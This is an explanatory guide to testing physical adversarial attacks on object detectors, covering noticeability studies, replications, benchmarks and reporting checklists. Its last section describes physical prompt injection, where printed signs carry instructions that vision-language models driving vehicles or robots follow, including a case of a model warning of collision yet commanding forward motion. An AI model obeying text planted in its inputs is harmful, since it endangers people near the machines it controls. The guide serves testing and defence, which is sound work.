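The canopy study allows the same calculation because it included clean videos. On the clear day, participants raised no alert in 86% of them, so the false-alarm rate was 14%. With a hit rate of 20%, this gives a d′ of 0.24, which supports the claim that the stripes are hard to notice. However, a press counted as a hit only when the stripes were visible, whereas a press at any time in a clean video seems to have counted as a false alarm. Counting false alarms over an interval of the same length could only lower their rate and raise d′.

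### Designing a sound test

The first decision is whether the observer is a driver, a passer-by, a guard or a maintenance worker, because this determines the distance, the viewing time and the task. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 30 metres before a sign in 2.2 seconds, so a picture that stays on the screen until the participant answers doesn't test whether a driver would notice the attack. The viewpoint in the canopy videos moved at only 8 to 10 km/h, so participants had several times longer to look than they would have at 50 km/h, and there was no other traffic to watch. The videos were also simulated, and rendered stripes may look more or less convincing than real ones.

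It is better to film the real printed object from the observer's position, or to let people walk or drive past it on a closed site. People may notice tape, glossy patches or lifting corners first.

The controls should include ordinary imperfect objects as well as clean ones. For a stickered stop sign, the imperfect controls would be a faded sign, one with graffiti and one with a few harmless stickers covering the same area. If people report the harmless stickers as often as the adversarial ones, the attack is no more suspicious than ordinary stickers, though a road crew might remove both.

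Participants need a believable task, such as judging the traffic or the weather. Questions should start open ("What do you remember about the junction?") and only later mention the sign. Asking participants to name the sign tests whether they still read it correctly. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) asked people whether they noticed anything abnormal that would make them take control, which prompts them to look for something wrong. After such a question, a participant's later judgements are no longer unprompted. Each person can therefore supply only one unprompted judgement, and the sample size is the number of people, however many pictures they see. The canopy study also excluded anyone who had guessed its purpose, and told the rest what it was afterwards.

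A separate group should be told exactly what to look for. Their results indicate how well a trained inspector would do, and the difference between the groups shows how much a warning would help.

### Success and visibility on the same print

Making a pattern less visible usually makes it weaker. *DAP* (Guesmi, Ding and colleagues, 2023) showed this with patches from an image generator with a setting that limits how far a patch may stray from typical pictures. Under a tight limit, the patches looked natural and cut a person detector's mean average precision to 23.4%. Loosening the limit brought precision down to 13.2% but made the patches look unrealistic.

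The trade-off between success and subtlety can vary, however. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) found that large, partly transparent patches could be more subtle than standard patches of the same size and still succeed more often. It measured subtlety with its own "obtrusiveness" score, and acknowledged that the score had not yet been linked to human perception.

A paper can hide the trade-off between fooling the detector and going unnoticed by measuring each on a different version of the attack. Suppose a bold sticker fools the detector in 80% of passes and is noticed by 60% of people, while a faint one fools it in 25% of passes and is noticed by 10%. Reporting the 80% next to the 10% would wrongly suggest that one sticker achieved both. The same problem is less obvious when people rate the digital file but the camera films the print, because printing changes the colours that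 both people and the camera see. *FlyTrap* avoided this by showing participants an umbrella from its physical experiments.

Knowing how often a printed attack works and how often drivers fail to notice it isn't enough to tell how often it works unnoticed. If the attack works in 80% of passes and the driver fails to notice it in 70%, it works unnoticed in anywhere from 50% to 70% of passes. The lower end is plausible when the pattern works best close up, where it is also easiest to see. A tester can narrow the range by measuring both rates in the same distance bands.

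### When nobody is watching

Much of this effort may be unnecessary for the many cameras that have no attentive person nearby. If a burglar's loud patterned jumper stops an alarm camera from detecting anyone in an empty warehouse, it hardly matters that the jumper is conspicuous on the recording the next morning. Gilmer and colleagues argue more generally that research should not assume attackers have to be subtle. In one of their examples, people who stream pirated boxing matches crop or refilm the picture to get past automatic filters, and viewers notice the changes but do not mind.

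This is a good reason to leave out the visibility limit when testing an unattended system. A manufacturer that tried only natural-looking patches on the warehouse camera would be testing weaker attacks than a burglar could use. But an attacker who doesn't need to be subtle can also use cruder methods. Gilmer and colleagues warn that studying labelling errors may miss what matters for security if an attacker has an easier route that doesn't need them. The patterned jumper should therefore have to work better than a plain blanket held in front of the body.

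Whether people notice the attack also matters if the object has to stay in place. The camera's owner may not notice a patch on a car park wall for months, but a cleaner could remove it on the first morning.

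## Repeating a published attack on new cameras, models and systems

Most published success rates come from a single team using its own prints, camera and copy of a model. When another team gets a different result, the explanation depends on which parts of the original test that team repeated.

### Four ways to repeat an attack

| Exercise | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Print the released pattern | The pattern works outside the original laboratory | The new print or set-up stops this pattern from working, but other patterns made the same way might still work |
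| Run the released code | The code produces patterns about as strong as the published ones | Settings are missing, the software has changed, or the original result was partly luck |
| Rebuild the method from the paper | The method works as described, without undocumented details | The description is incomplete, or the rebuilt version has a fault |
| Apply the old pattern to a newer model | The pattern exploits a weakness that both models share | The newer model resists this pattern, which doesn't contradict a claim about the older one |

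The words "reproduce" and "replicate" do not reliably distinguish these exercises. *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, from the computing society ACM, uses "reproduced" when a different team gets the same result with the same set-up. ACM called this "replicated" until 2020. It is clearer to state which files, prints, cameras and models the second team used.

The code and other files needed to repeat an attack are often unavailable. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found source code for 7 of 34 papers from security conferences, compared with more than half of those from computer vision and machine learning conferences. Released code may not run. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an audit of 744 papers on AI and security from 2013 to 2022, which took more than eight person-years. Only 298 papers came with code or other files, and the auditors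 could run 46% of these. Of the repositories they tested, 20% gave the published results. That is at most about 60 papers, or 8% of the total.

The audit covered AI security research in general. To repeat a physical attack, a second team needs the exact pattern file for printing and the original photographs for checking the scores, as well as the code.

### Rebuilding a traffic sign attack

In 2023, Hamon and Junklewitz argued in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* that how hard an attack is to repeat should affect how seriously security analysts take it. They judged feasibility by whether an analyst can reproduce the attack from its published description or code, and whether an attacker could carry it out in real conditions.

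The researchers used GRAPHITE, a method for making patches that cause a classifier to misread traffic signs, as their test case. They wrote their own version from the paper and the public code, then ran it on the same dataset and classifier design as the original. Some settings appeared only in the code, and they had to fix faults in it.

Researchers who repeated the attack nearly reproduced its digital result: their patch worked under 75.37% of simulated changes in view and light, compared with the published 77.53%. But the figure fell to 54.97% when they used a different set of simulated changes. They suspect that the attack is partly tailored to the changes its designers chose. In a further digital test, the attack scored 70% without added changes and 23% when they altered the perspective. It scored between 7% and 18% when they combined changes in rotation, colour, brightness and perspective.

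They also printed patches on ordinary A4 paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. A small adjustment to the camera could make the attack succeed or fail, while lighting mattered less. This part of the study was exploratory, and they reported no success rate.

Hamon and Junklewitz report that they could not find a stable way to produce robust printed patches in the time they had, and conclude that this lowers the realistic threat. The argument is reasonable for attackers with similar time and skills. It applies less to a well-funded attacker, and would no longer hold if someone released a reliable tool.

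### Old patterns on newer detectors

Patches made for an old detector can lose most of their effect on a recent one. In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) rendered seven earlier patches, released by their original authors, on the clothes of simulated pedestrians seen from above. On YOLOv2, a detector from 2017, the patches hid the person in 40% to 69% of pictures, compared with 13% to 17% for plain white, grey and noise patches. With six of the seven patches, three small detectors from 2023 to 2025 (YOLOv8n, YOLOv10n and YOLOv12n) missed only 2% to 8% of people.

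The ranking also changed, with NatPatch the strongest of the seven patches on YOLOv2 and the weakest on YOLOv8n. The tests on the newer detectors did not include plain patches for comparison, so it is unclear whether the older patches had any adversarial effect on those detectors.

These results do not show that the newer detectors are safe. Huang and colleagues also made their own patch on YOLOv2, and it reduced the share of people YOLOv8n found to 64%. YOLOv12n still found 92%.

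Patches may transfer better between detectors of similar age. *Detecting Aimbot Cheaters in MOGs* (2026), which uses patches to catch cheating software in video games, found that patches made on YOLO11 also worked on YOLO12 and YOLO26. Larger patches generally transferred better. For the smallest patches, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell to about 21% on YOLO12 and 46% on YOLO26, which the paper describes as almost impractical.

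In *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection* (2024), Bayer, Münch and colleagues made ten patches on each of 28 detectors. They pasted all 280 onto pictures of people and measured how far each patch lowered each detector's mean average precision. The larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models, the newest YOLO versions tested, were among the most resistant to patches made on other families of detector. Patches made on these models also transferred best. An old patch's failure on a new detector is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could do by making a fresh patch on a current model.

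*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* extended this kind of digital test to 21 detectors, from YOLOv9 to YOLOv12. In some settings, patches made against a detector already trained to resist patches affected ordinary detectors more than patches made against a detector without that training.

Bayer and colleagues also found that patches made with most other detector families were stronger against YOLO-NAS, another recent detector, than patches made with YOLO-NAS itself. A white-box test is therefore not always the worst case, so a team that repeats only that test may underestimate the danger. The choice of control also matters, since all 28 detectors were sensitive to a mid-grey patch, possibly because their training pictures used the same grey as padding.

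The study was digital, so it does not show whether any of these rankings would hold for patches that are printed and photographed. Bayer and colleagues also placed every patch at the centre of the person, at a fixed size relative to the body. Printing a few patches from each family and photographing them at several distances would test whether the newer detectors remain resistant, and the patches made on them remain strong, under physical conditions.

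### Finding where the attack stops working

To find the cause of a failure, the team should start from the original result and change one thing at a time:

1. Run the original detector on the original photographs. If the result differs from the published one, check the model file, thresholds and scoring rule before printing anything.
2. Paste the original pattern into new pictures and run the same detector. A team that has rebuilt the method should paste its own pattern into the same pictures, since a weaker result would point to a fault in the rebuild.
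3. Print the pattern and photograph it with the camera model used in the original test.
4. Photograph the same print from the same positions with a new camera.
5. Run the new detector on those photographs.

In a hypothetical example, a paper reports that a printed patch hides a person in 80% of photographs. A second laboratory prints its own copy, tests it with its own camera and a newer detector, and finds that the patch hides the person in 12%. The laboratory then works through the five steps, using the same 100 placements from step 2 onwards.

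| Step | Missed with patch | Missed with grey control | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original detector and photographs | 79% | 5% | 74 points |
| 2. Patch pasted into new pictures | 81% | 6% | 75 points |
| 3. New print, original camera model | 74% | 6% | 68 points |
| 4. New camera | 22% | 6% | 16 points |
| 5. New detector | 12% | 4% | 8 points |

The large drop occurs at step 4. The earlier steps rule out the scoring, the pattern file and the print as the main cause, so the laboratory should next compare the patch's width in pixels, the exposure and the image processing on the two cameras. The small drop between steps 2 and 3 could be chance.

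Without these steps, the laboratory might have attributed the attack's weaker effect to the newer detector. It cannot tell from step 5 how vulnerable that detector is, because the new camera had already removed most of the attack's effect. It could find out without taking new pictures by running the newer detector on the photographs from step 3. If the detector missed the person in 70% of them, and in few of the control photographs, it would be about as vulnerable as the old one.

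If the original camera model is unavailable, steps 3 and 4 have to be combined, and it helps to photograph the print with several cameras. If the attack fails on all of them, the print becomes a more likely cause, though the cameras could all differ from the original in the same way.

### Fragile attack or weak replication

A failed replication can mean that the attack works only in narrow conditions, or that the second team carried it out badly. To tell these apart, the team first has to match the published result under the original conditions.

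The print tests by Biton and colleagues, in which even the pasted patches rarely hid the object, show why. The team made the patches with two older attacks, DPatch and Robust DPatch, using a software library's default settings. The weak results could equally be due to poorly chosen settings or to fragile attacks. The printed DPatch result also doesn't contradict any earlier physical claim, because the original DPatch experiments were entirely digital (Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues, 2022, *Suppress with a Patch*).

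Pavlitskaya and colleagues optimised a patch for a fixed position at the centre of the picture, where its attack success rate (ASR) was 95%. Moving it by one pixel cut the ASR to about 18%. A second team could get the lower figure just because its software rounds positions differently. The replication would have caused the discrepancy, but the result would still expose a real weakness in the attack, since nobody can place a printed patch in front of a camera to within a pixel.

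The team also has to decide how close a result must be to the published one to count as a match. Pavlitskaya and colleagues repeated one optimisation ten times, changing only the random seed, and the ASR varied by up to 3.75 points. Rebuilt attacks can differ by much more. Of the three that Wang and colleagues prepared for their car tests, two came within 3 points of the published rate and one exceeded it by 24. Tests with few photographs add further uncertainty. If the original attack succeeded in 16 of 20 independent photographs (80%) and the repeat in 11 of 20 (55%), chance alone would produce a gap that large more than one time in ten.

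If the team matches the original result and the attack then fails under a change that the paper claimed it could withstand, the attack is fragile. If the paper didn't claim the attack could withstand that change, the failure shows a limit of the attack but doesn't contradict the paper. If the team can't match the original result, it should ask for the original files and advice before drawing conclusions. If a careful repeat with those files still gives a much lower success rate in the original conditions, the published figure was probably too high, perhaps because it came from a small or selected set of trials.

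### When the system changes between tests

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *HAPI*, sent the same data to commercial AI services repeatedly between 2020 and 2022 to measure how often deployed systems change. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset they tested. Individual predictions can also change with little effect on accuracy. On one face dataset, about 3% of the predictions from Microsoft's emotion recognition service changed while its accuracy stayed almost the same.

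Confidence scores can also change when the predictions do not, and this can alter the result of any test with a fixed threshold. Suppose a detector gives an object a score of 0.90 when clean and 0.54 with a patch, and the threshold is 0.5. If an update lowers every score by 10%, to 0.81 and 0.49, the clean object is still detected but the attack now succeeds, even though the patch reduces confidence by the same proportion as before. Retesting the clean baseline therefore means recording its scores as well as whether the system detects the object. If a car displays only an icon and no score, the tester can instead measure the distance at which a clean stop sign first appears on the display.

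The security company McAfee reported in 2020 that a strip of black tape about two inches long made the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. The same approach did not fool the latest Mobileye camera, fitted in a 2020 car, in testing that McAfee called "very limited". Mobileye also told McAfee that newer versions dealt with the problem. The older result still applies to cars with the older camera but is not evidence about the newer one. The comparison does not show whether the difference comes from new hardware, new software or the small number of tests.

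Testers should record the hardware and software versions at the start and end of every session, and repeat the clean runs whenever either changes. Where a car does not store an approval number for its software, UN Regulation 156, in the text published by the legal database Lexploria, requires the software versions to be readable through the standard diagnostic port. Online services may not disclose a version, so testers should run the clean and attacked trials close together and save a fixed set of clean pictures to send again later.

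Every claim should include a date and a version. "Fooled the EyeQ3 version of the Mobileye camera in two 2016 Teslas, reported to the manufacturers in 2019" remains accurate after an update, whereas "fools Mobileye cameras" may not.

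## Shared datasets, benchmarks and reporting rules

When two teams use different prints, cameras and distances, their success rates do not show which attack is stronger. A benchmark avoids this by putting every attack through the same test, which is hard to do with photographs. APRICOT's pictures of printed patches are public, but adding a new attack would mean printing it and taking new pictures. Most later benchmarks therefore add the patch with software, either to a virtual scene or to a real photograph.

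### AttackScenes

In *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2019) introduced AttackScenes, which they call the first standardised dataset for comparing physical attacks. It has 20 virtual scenes, half of them indoors, with 18 cameras and three light levels in each. Every design therefore appears in the same 1,080 views, on a virtual person who stands, walks or sits.

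The UPC paper used the dataset to compare its own attack with three earlier ones, remade under the same conditions. One version of Faster R-CNN detected the standing person in 7% of pictures with UPC, 70% with ShapeShifter and 77% with an ordinary adversarial patch. When the person walked, the rates were 4%, 39% and 31%. ShapeShifter was therefore more effective than the patch when the person stood but less effective when the person walked, although the scenes, cameras and lights were identical.

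Huang and colleagues also photographed volunteers wearing their patterns. The virtual scenes correctly predicted that the design with the most patterned areas would work best and that ordinary pictures on the same clothes would have almost no effect. They predicted the effect of pose less accurately. The detector found 46% of sitting people and 7% of standing people in the virtual scenes, but 22% and 17% in the photographs. The photographs did not include the earlier attacks, so they cannot confirm UPC's lead over them.

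### Patches on real street photographs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that simulates adversarial patches on real street photographs. It contains 14,651 traffic signs in 8,433 photographs from around the world, and each sign has its own settings for pasting a patch realistically.

The first setting is geometric. Software traces the sign's outline and finds four known points on it, such as corners. It uses their positions to work out how the sign is turned and tilted, then warps the patch to match. A triangular sign has only three such points, so the software uses a simpler correction.

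The second setting adjusts the lighting:

relit patch = (bright value − dark value) × original patch + dark value

The dark value is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and the bright value is the 80th. On a shaded sign these might be 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a black patch pixel becomes 0.1 and a white one becomes 0.4. The same two values apply to the whole patch, so a shadow across half of the sign does not continue onto the patch.

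A street photograph does not show a sign's true size. The REAP-S version of the benchmark, which sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size, uses the standard size for American expressways. If a sign is actually 24 inches wide and the benchmark assumes 36, a "10-inch" patch on it corresponds to a real patch of only 6.7 inches.

To check the pasting, the team photographed 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch, and pasted the same patches into the clean photographs. The full geometric correction placed the corners more accurately than just moving and resizing the patch, with a typical error of 1.13 against 1.72. The typical colour error was 0.11. These errors measure how closely a pasted patch resembles a printed one, but not how often the printed one would fool a detector.

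The team then compared REAP-S with a simpler digital test, which pastes a single clean drawing of each type of sign onto street scenes and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. The table gives the ASR, counting only signs the detector detected when they had no patch. The large attack uses two 10-by-20-inch patches.

| Detector and test | 10 × 10 inches | 10 × 20 inches | Two of 10 × 20 inches |
|---|---|---|---|
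| Faster R-CNN, drawn signs | 73.1% | 88.3% | 99.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, REAP-S | 39.2% | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF, drawn signs | 88.6% | 91.1% | 100% |
| YOLOF, REAP-S | 38.9% | 52.8% | 86.1% |
| DINO, drawn signs | 56.9% | 72.6% | 96.4% |
| DINO, REAP-S | 28.0% | 38.4% | 83.5% |

The simpler test overstated attack success in every case, most of all for small patches, and poorly predicted which types of sign were easiest to attack. Lighting explains part of the difference. Removing the lighting adjustment raised the ASR by 23 points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN, while changes to the geometry mattered less. The drawn signs also differ from the real ones in other ways, and the team optimised a separate set of patches for each test.

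Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less effective than previously believed. The table supports this for small patches, but the largest ones defeated all three detectors more than 80% of the time. The paper's text also understates the rise in missed signs from the smallest patch on REAP-S, giving it as 8 to 12 percentage points when the paper's table gives 23 to 32.

On the main version of the benchmark, which has 100 classes of sign, the smallest patch raised the miss rate by only 11 to 18 points. But the attacker could use just five pictures to make each patch on this version, compared with 50 on REAP-S. A benchmark with such a tight limit may underestimate what a real attacker could do.

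REAP is more useful for comparing detectors and patch sizes than for ranking attacks. The two attacks tested on it, RP2 and DPatch, showed no significant difference. The main results also don't include a plain patch of the same size for comparison, so some of the missed detections may come from the patch covering the sign.

### PADetBench

*PADetBench* gives up real photographs in exchange for more control. It uses the CARLA simulator and covers 23 attacks on vehicles, people and traffic signs. In the main test, each pattern for vehicles or people appears in 7,200 pictures:

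3 objects × 10 kinds of weather × 2 vertical angles × 8 directions × 5 distances × 3 locations = 7,200

The clean object and one covered in random noise appear in the same views. The benchmark runs 48 detectors and reports more than 8,000 evaluations, each a run of one detector on one set of pictures.

Attacks on vehicles reduced the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, and attacks on people reduced it by less than 20%. The vehicle attack ACTIVE succeeded more than 70% of the time on some detectors, but most attacks worked poorly against newer detectors such as recent YOLO models. Detectors that were more accurate on clean pictures were not necessarily harder to fool. Most of the patterns were made to attack older models, so the benchmark does not test new attacks made for the newer ones.

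The benchmark defines ASR differently from most physical tests:

ASR = 1 − recall with the attack ÷ recall on the clean object

This is a proportional loss of recall. It was sometimes negative for people, because some detectors found the person more often with the pattern than without it. The formula also does not account for the random-noise control. In a smaller comparison under easier conditions, YOLOv7 scored 93 on the clean vehicle, 85 with random noise and 83 with CAMOU, an early camouflage attack. CAMOU's ASR by this formula is about 11%, but random noise alone would score about 9%.

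The same comparison checked the benchmark against other researchers' published results. Once the team removed bad weather, darkness and long distances, the benchmark's scores were within two points of the published ones. This is good evidence that the software reproduces earlier results, but it does not test the ranking against new photographs.

### Equal conditions and valid conditions

*PADetBench* argues that simulation is fairer because nobody can take perfectly matched photographs of two attacks. The sun moves and the camera shifts between shots. It illustrates this with photographs from earlier comparisons, in which the viewing angles and shadows differ.

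Simulation can test every attack from identical views, but the renderer's errors can still help one attack more than another. CARLA, for example, can display colours that no printer can produce, which helps attacks that rely on those colours but not attacks designed for ordinary ink.

In a hypothetical example, printed attack A succeeds 40% of the time and printed attack B 55%, but the renderer adds 25 points to A and 5 to B, so A leads by 65% to 60%. With 7,200 independent pictures of each, the margin of error is only about 1 point, so the benchmark would almost certainly rank the weaker attack first. A physical test with 50 independent placements of each attack, in randomly varying light, would put B ahead more than 90% of the time. More trials average out random differences in the conditions but don't reduce the renderer's bias.

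In tests by Lou and colleagues, the ACTIVE camouflage showed this kind of reversal, ranking lower in CARLA than on the printed model car.

*PADetBench* also asks readers to guess which pictures in a set are simulated, then reveals that all of them are. This shows that the graphics can fool people, but a detector may still respond to differences that people overlook. A simulator therefore needs a check like AdvScene's comparison with matched photographs. A small check of the benchmark's ranking would be to print four attacks from different parts of the table, photograph them, and compare their order with the benchmark's. A random order would match only 1 time in 24.

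Matched conditions are still worth having, especially in a small physical test where one passing cloud could affect half the trials. Testers can come close to matching conditions outdoors by swapping prints at each position, as with an attack and its control.

*PBCAT* (2025), which presents a way of training detectors to resist physical attacks, considers digital tests sufficient for judging such a defence because attacks usually succeed more often digitally than in print. However, printing does not weaken every attack in every position. AdvScene's printed patches outperformed the pasted ones close up and nearly head-on. A defence could also pass a digital test by recognising something that only pasted patches have, such as unprintable colours or unnaturally sharp edges.

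### A single score for six qualities

A strong attack may be expensive, and a cheap one may be easy to notice. The hexagonal indicator of physical adversarial attack (hiPAA) scores six such qualities from 0 to 1 and combines them into one number.

| Part | Weight | How the score is set |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.3 | Proportional loss of accuracy, taken from each attack's own paper |
| Robustness | 0.2 | Number of factors considered, out of six: other models, lighting, background, distance, angle and rotation |
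| Stealthiness | 0.2 | Ratings by 30 people |
| Aesthetics | 0.1 | Ratings by the same people |
| Practicability | 0.1 | Ratings by the same people |
| Economics | 0.1 | Reported or estimated cost |

The robustness score depends on which of six factors a method takes into account, not on how well the attack survives them. A method that considers all six could therefore get full marks even if its attack failed under every one.

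A printed attack can fail despite a high effectiveness score. T-SEA scores 0.99, but in the six-camera test described earlier, the printed T-SEA patch hid the person in only 1 of 120 photographs. The score's designers acknowledge a weakness in the accuracy figures, which come from papers that used different detectors, pictures and measures.

They also acknowledge that fixed weights do not suit every situation. Among attacks on person detectors, NAP scores 0.73 overall and T-SEA 0.60, largely because NAP looks more natural. For an alarm camera that nobody watches, a tester might leave out stealthiness and aesthetics and rescale the other weights. NAP would then score 0.68 and T-SEA 0.76.

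Different schemes can also give opposite results for the same attack. AdvCaT, a camouflage pattern for clothing, has the highest hiPAA total of any attack on person detectors (0.89), but its median ASR in *PADetBench* is 0%. Neither result comes from a new physical test, so a buyer of security cameras could not safely rely on either.

Publishing the parts separately is more informative. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) does this for the visual quality of digital attacks. It reports nine measures because they can disagree and because an attacker can optimise a picture to score well on any one of them.

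The table compares the four proposals.

| Proposal | What stays the same | What is real | Attacks and models | Check against photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackScenes | Scenes, cameras, lights and poses | Nothing in the virtual test | Four attacks, mainly on Faster R-CNN | Only the team's own patterns |
| REAP | Signs, photographs and patch sizes | Everything except the patch | Two attacks, three detectors and a hardened version of each | Patch position and colour |
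| *PADetBench* | Every simulated condition | Nothing | 23 attacks, 48 detectors | Scores compared with published ones |
| hiPAA | The six parts and their weights | Depends on each original paper | Many attacks, each with its own models | No common physical test |

### Test protocols in 2026

Researchers have not settled on a common protocol for physical tests. The recent tests by Shrestha et al., Woo et al. and Bagley et al. differ in their objects, distances and success criteria. NIST's 2025 classification provides common terms for attacks, and UN Regulation 156 covers vehicle software updates, but neither sets out a procedure for testing a printed patch. Carmakers and commercial laboratories may have unpublished procedures.

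Digital tests have more in common than physical ones. Yan and colleagues, for instance, tested seven detectors on INRIA and MS-COCO, two widely used image datasets. Using the same images makes digital scores easier to compare, but the datasets do not specify how to print or photograph a patch.

Even teams using the same simulator often build their own tests. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) created a new dataset in the CARLA simulator to allow a fair comparison with earlier work. It has 80 locations, four lighting conditions and distances from 5 to 40 metres. The team made its attacks in 60 locations and tested them in the other 20, which is good practice. But the scores are not directly comparable with those from *PADetBench*, which uses different views and weather.

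*Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) proposes a standard protocol for testing attacks on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The protocol covers recorded data and simulation. It leaves out physical tests because they are complex, expensive and not standardised, though the paper does include a small physical experiment. The last reason is circular, since physical tests will remain unstandardised as long as protocols exclude them.

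### A reporting checklist

A team can report its test properly without an agreed protocol. The hiPAA paper calls for studies to disclose the attack object's material, size and production method, as well as the lighting, background and distance. The checklist below adds controls, as in *PADetBench*, and the details readers need to interpret a success rate. The right-hand column applies the checklist to a published *PADetBench* result for the sticker attack RP2 on Faster R-CNN.

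| Item | What to report | RP2 on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Type, real size, and share covered by the pattern | Simulated traffic sign |
| Print | Printer, material, finish, size, mounting and number of copies | None, because the software applies the pattern |
| Camera | Model, lens, settings, and the pattern's width in pixels | CARLA's virtual camera |
| Model | Name, version, and the model used to make the attack | Exact configuration file named; the original RP2 studies attacked other models |
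| Conditions | Distance, angle, light, weather and speed, with ranges | Distance varies in a controlled series |
| Controls | Clean object and a plain or unoptimised pattern, in the same views | Clean sign, but no random-noise version for signs |
| Criterion | Formula, confidence threshold and overlap threshold | Recall "at 0.5", which the paper calls a confidence threshold although the measure's name normally refers to overlap |
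| Trials | Independent trials, frames in each, and an interval | 100 pictures in each single-factor test; no interval beside the result |
| Failures | Failed designs, excluded trials and reasons | Results for all 48 detectors, including those on which an attack backfired |
| Files | Pattern, code, raw pictures and scores | Code and datasets public |

The entry does well on releasing files and reporting unfavourable results, but the number of trials is less clear. A recall of 0.891 is impossible with 100 pictures of one sign each, so the test must have used a different number of signs or averaged the results differently.

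Faster R-CNN's recall fell from 0.891 on the clean sign to 0.863 with RP2. That is an ASR of 3.1% by the benchmark's formula and an attack gain of 2.8 percentage points. RP2 lowered recall on all 48 detectors, by at most 7.4 percentage points, so the small effect is probably not specific to Faster R-CNN. The drop could still come from covering part of the sign. The benchmark has no control for this, although running one in a simulator would take little more than computer time.

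## Testing vision-language models and robots

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly score bounding boxes, which software can compare directly with the right answer. A vision-language model outputs text instead, and researchers now use such models to plan routes for cars, drones and small robots. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, usually of a robot arm. Optimised patches can mislead both kinds of model, and so can a printed sign with an instruction on it, which the model may follow as if its user had written it. Security researchers call the use of such signs physical prompt injection.

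### Judging a reply

| What the tester scores | Example of a successful attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A word in the reply | The reply contains "stop" | The model may mention the word while rejecting the instruction |
| The final command | The model chooses "proceed" with an obstacle ahead | Other software may block the command |
| A written plan | The plan leaves out a safety check | Graders may disagree about which steps matter |
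| A completed action | The cup is not on the shelf when time runs out | The outcome does not show which decision went wrong |

A model's reply can contain reasoning that conflicts with its command. In a test by Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (*CHAI*, 2025), GPT-4o's output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by a command to move a small robotic vehicle forward, with a sign cited as the reason. A judge who gave credit for the warning would have marked the reply as safe even though the command was dangerous.

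Many teams use another AI model as the judge, and its mistakes can distort the attack gain. Suppose it marks 5% of safe replies as unsafe and 10% of unsafe ones as safe. If the true rate of unsafe replies is 4% without a sign and 80% with one, the measured rates will be 8.4% and 73%, a gain of about 65 points instead of 76. People can estimate both error rates by grading a random sample of replies without knowing which came from attacked pictures.

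Tests should record refusals separately from successful and failed attacks. If a drone's model responds that it cannot determine which roof is safe, the drone has not landed in the wrong place, but it may run out of power while waiting. Counting that refusal as a successful attack would exaggerate the attacker's control, but the disruption would be missed if the refusal counted as a failed attack.

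Replies can also vary when the input stays the same, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Burbano and colleagues ran a driving model eleven times on each clean picture and treated its most common command as the correct one. If six runs gave "brake" and five gave "go", a single reply of "go" under attack would count as a success, although the model gave that reply in nearly half of the clean runs. Running the model several times with and without the sign lets testers compare how often it gives that reply in each case. All those replies still describe one picture, so they count as one trial.

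### RedPhys

*REDPHYS* (Lou, Zheng and Zhao, 2026) describes a platform for comparing attacks on models that answer questions about physical scenes. Its 832 cases cover seven areas, including driving, grasping and robot manipulation. Each case has a picture, a multiple-choice question and a correct answer. The team ran 12 attack methods on 13 vision-language models, which produced 129,792 replies. They applied every attack digitally, so "physical" refers only to the scenes.

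The tested model explains its reasoning and puts its answer on the last line. A smaller language model then extracts the answer without seeing the picture, so a pattern in the picture cannot mislead it directly. A rule-based program agreed with the smaller model on 99.65% of replies, so the extraction is reliable, but finding a multiple-choice answer is much easier than grading a free-form plan.

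Any wrong answer counts as a successful attack, even if the model would have been wrong without the attack. The models erred on 32.9% of clean cases on average, so the last column shows the success rate minus that figure.

| Method | What it changes | ASR | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptInject | Adds an instruction to the written question | 64.8% | 31.9 points |
| Chain-of-Attack | Makes faint changes across the picture | 54.6% | 21.7 points |
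| FigStep | Adds a second picture containing misleading text | 49.4% | 16.5 points |
| ImageMix | Blends in a picture of a wrong answer, without optimisation | 44.8% | 11.9 points |
| PhysPatch | Makes faint changes in selected regions | 33.0% | 0.1 points |

PhysPatch represents printed patches in this comparison, but it could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Real patches have no such limit, so PhysPatch's near-zero gain is weak evidence about them.

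Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. Within one family, the largest version answered more clean questions correctly than the smallest (72.8% versus 68.9%), but PromptInject succeeded about 64% of the time against both. Two models with extra training in physical reasoning were among the most vulnerable.

Each case ran once for each model-attack pair, and the results have no error bars. With 832 cases, the margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 3 points, not counting variation between optimisation runs. The broad differences in the table are larger than that, but FigStep and another method, AnyAttack (49.9%), are too close to rank.

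The team also imitated some effects of photography by rotating, resizing and brightening or darkening 400 of the attacked pictures for one model. The FOA attack's success rate fell from 49.5% to 42.2%, while Chain-of-Attack's rose from 55.2% to 58.2%.

Not every wrong answer is dangerous. Annotators judged that 74% of the wrong answers chosen as targets in driving cases would be unsafe if carried out, compared with 37% in manipulation cases.

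### Printed signs on real vehicles

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put written instructions on everyday objects such as bags and books. They tested ten models in two simulators and six of them on a small ground vehicle. They counted an attack as successful if a chosen word appeared in the model's reply. For those six models, the average attack success rate on navigation tasks was 94% in the urban simulator, 89% in the indoor one and 94% on the real vehicle.

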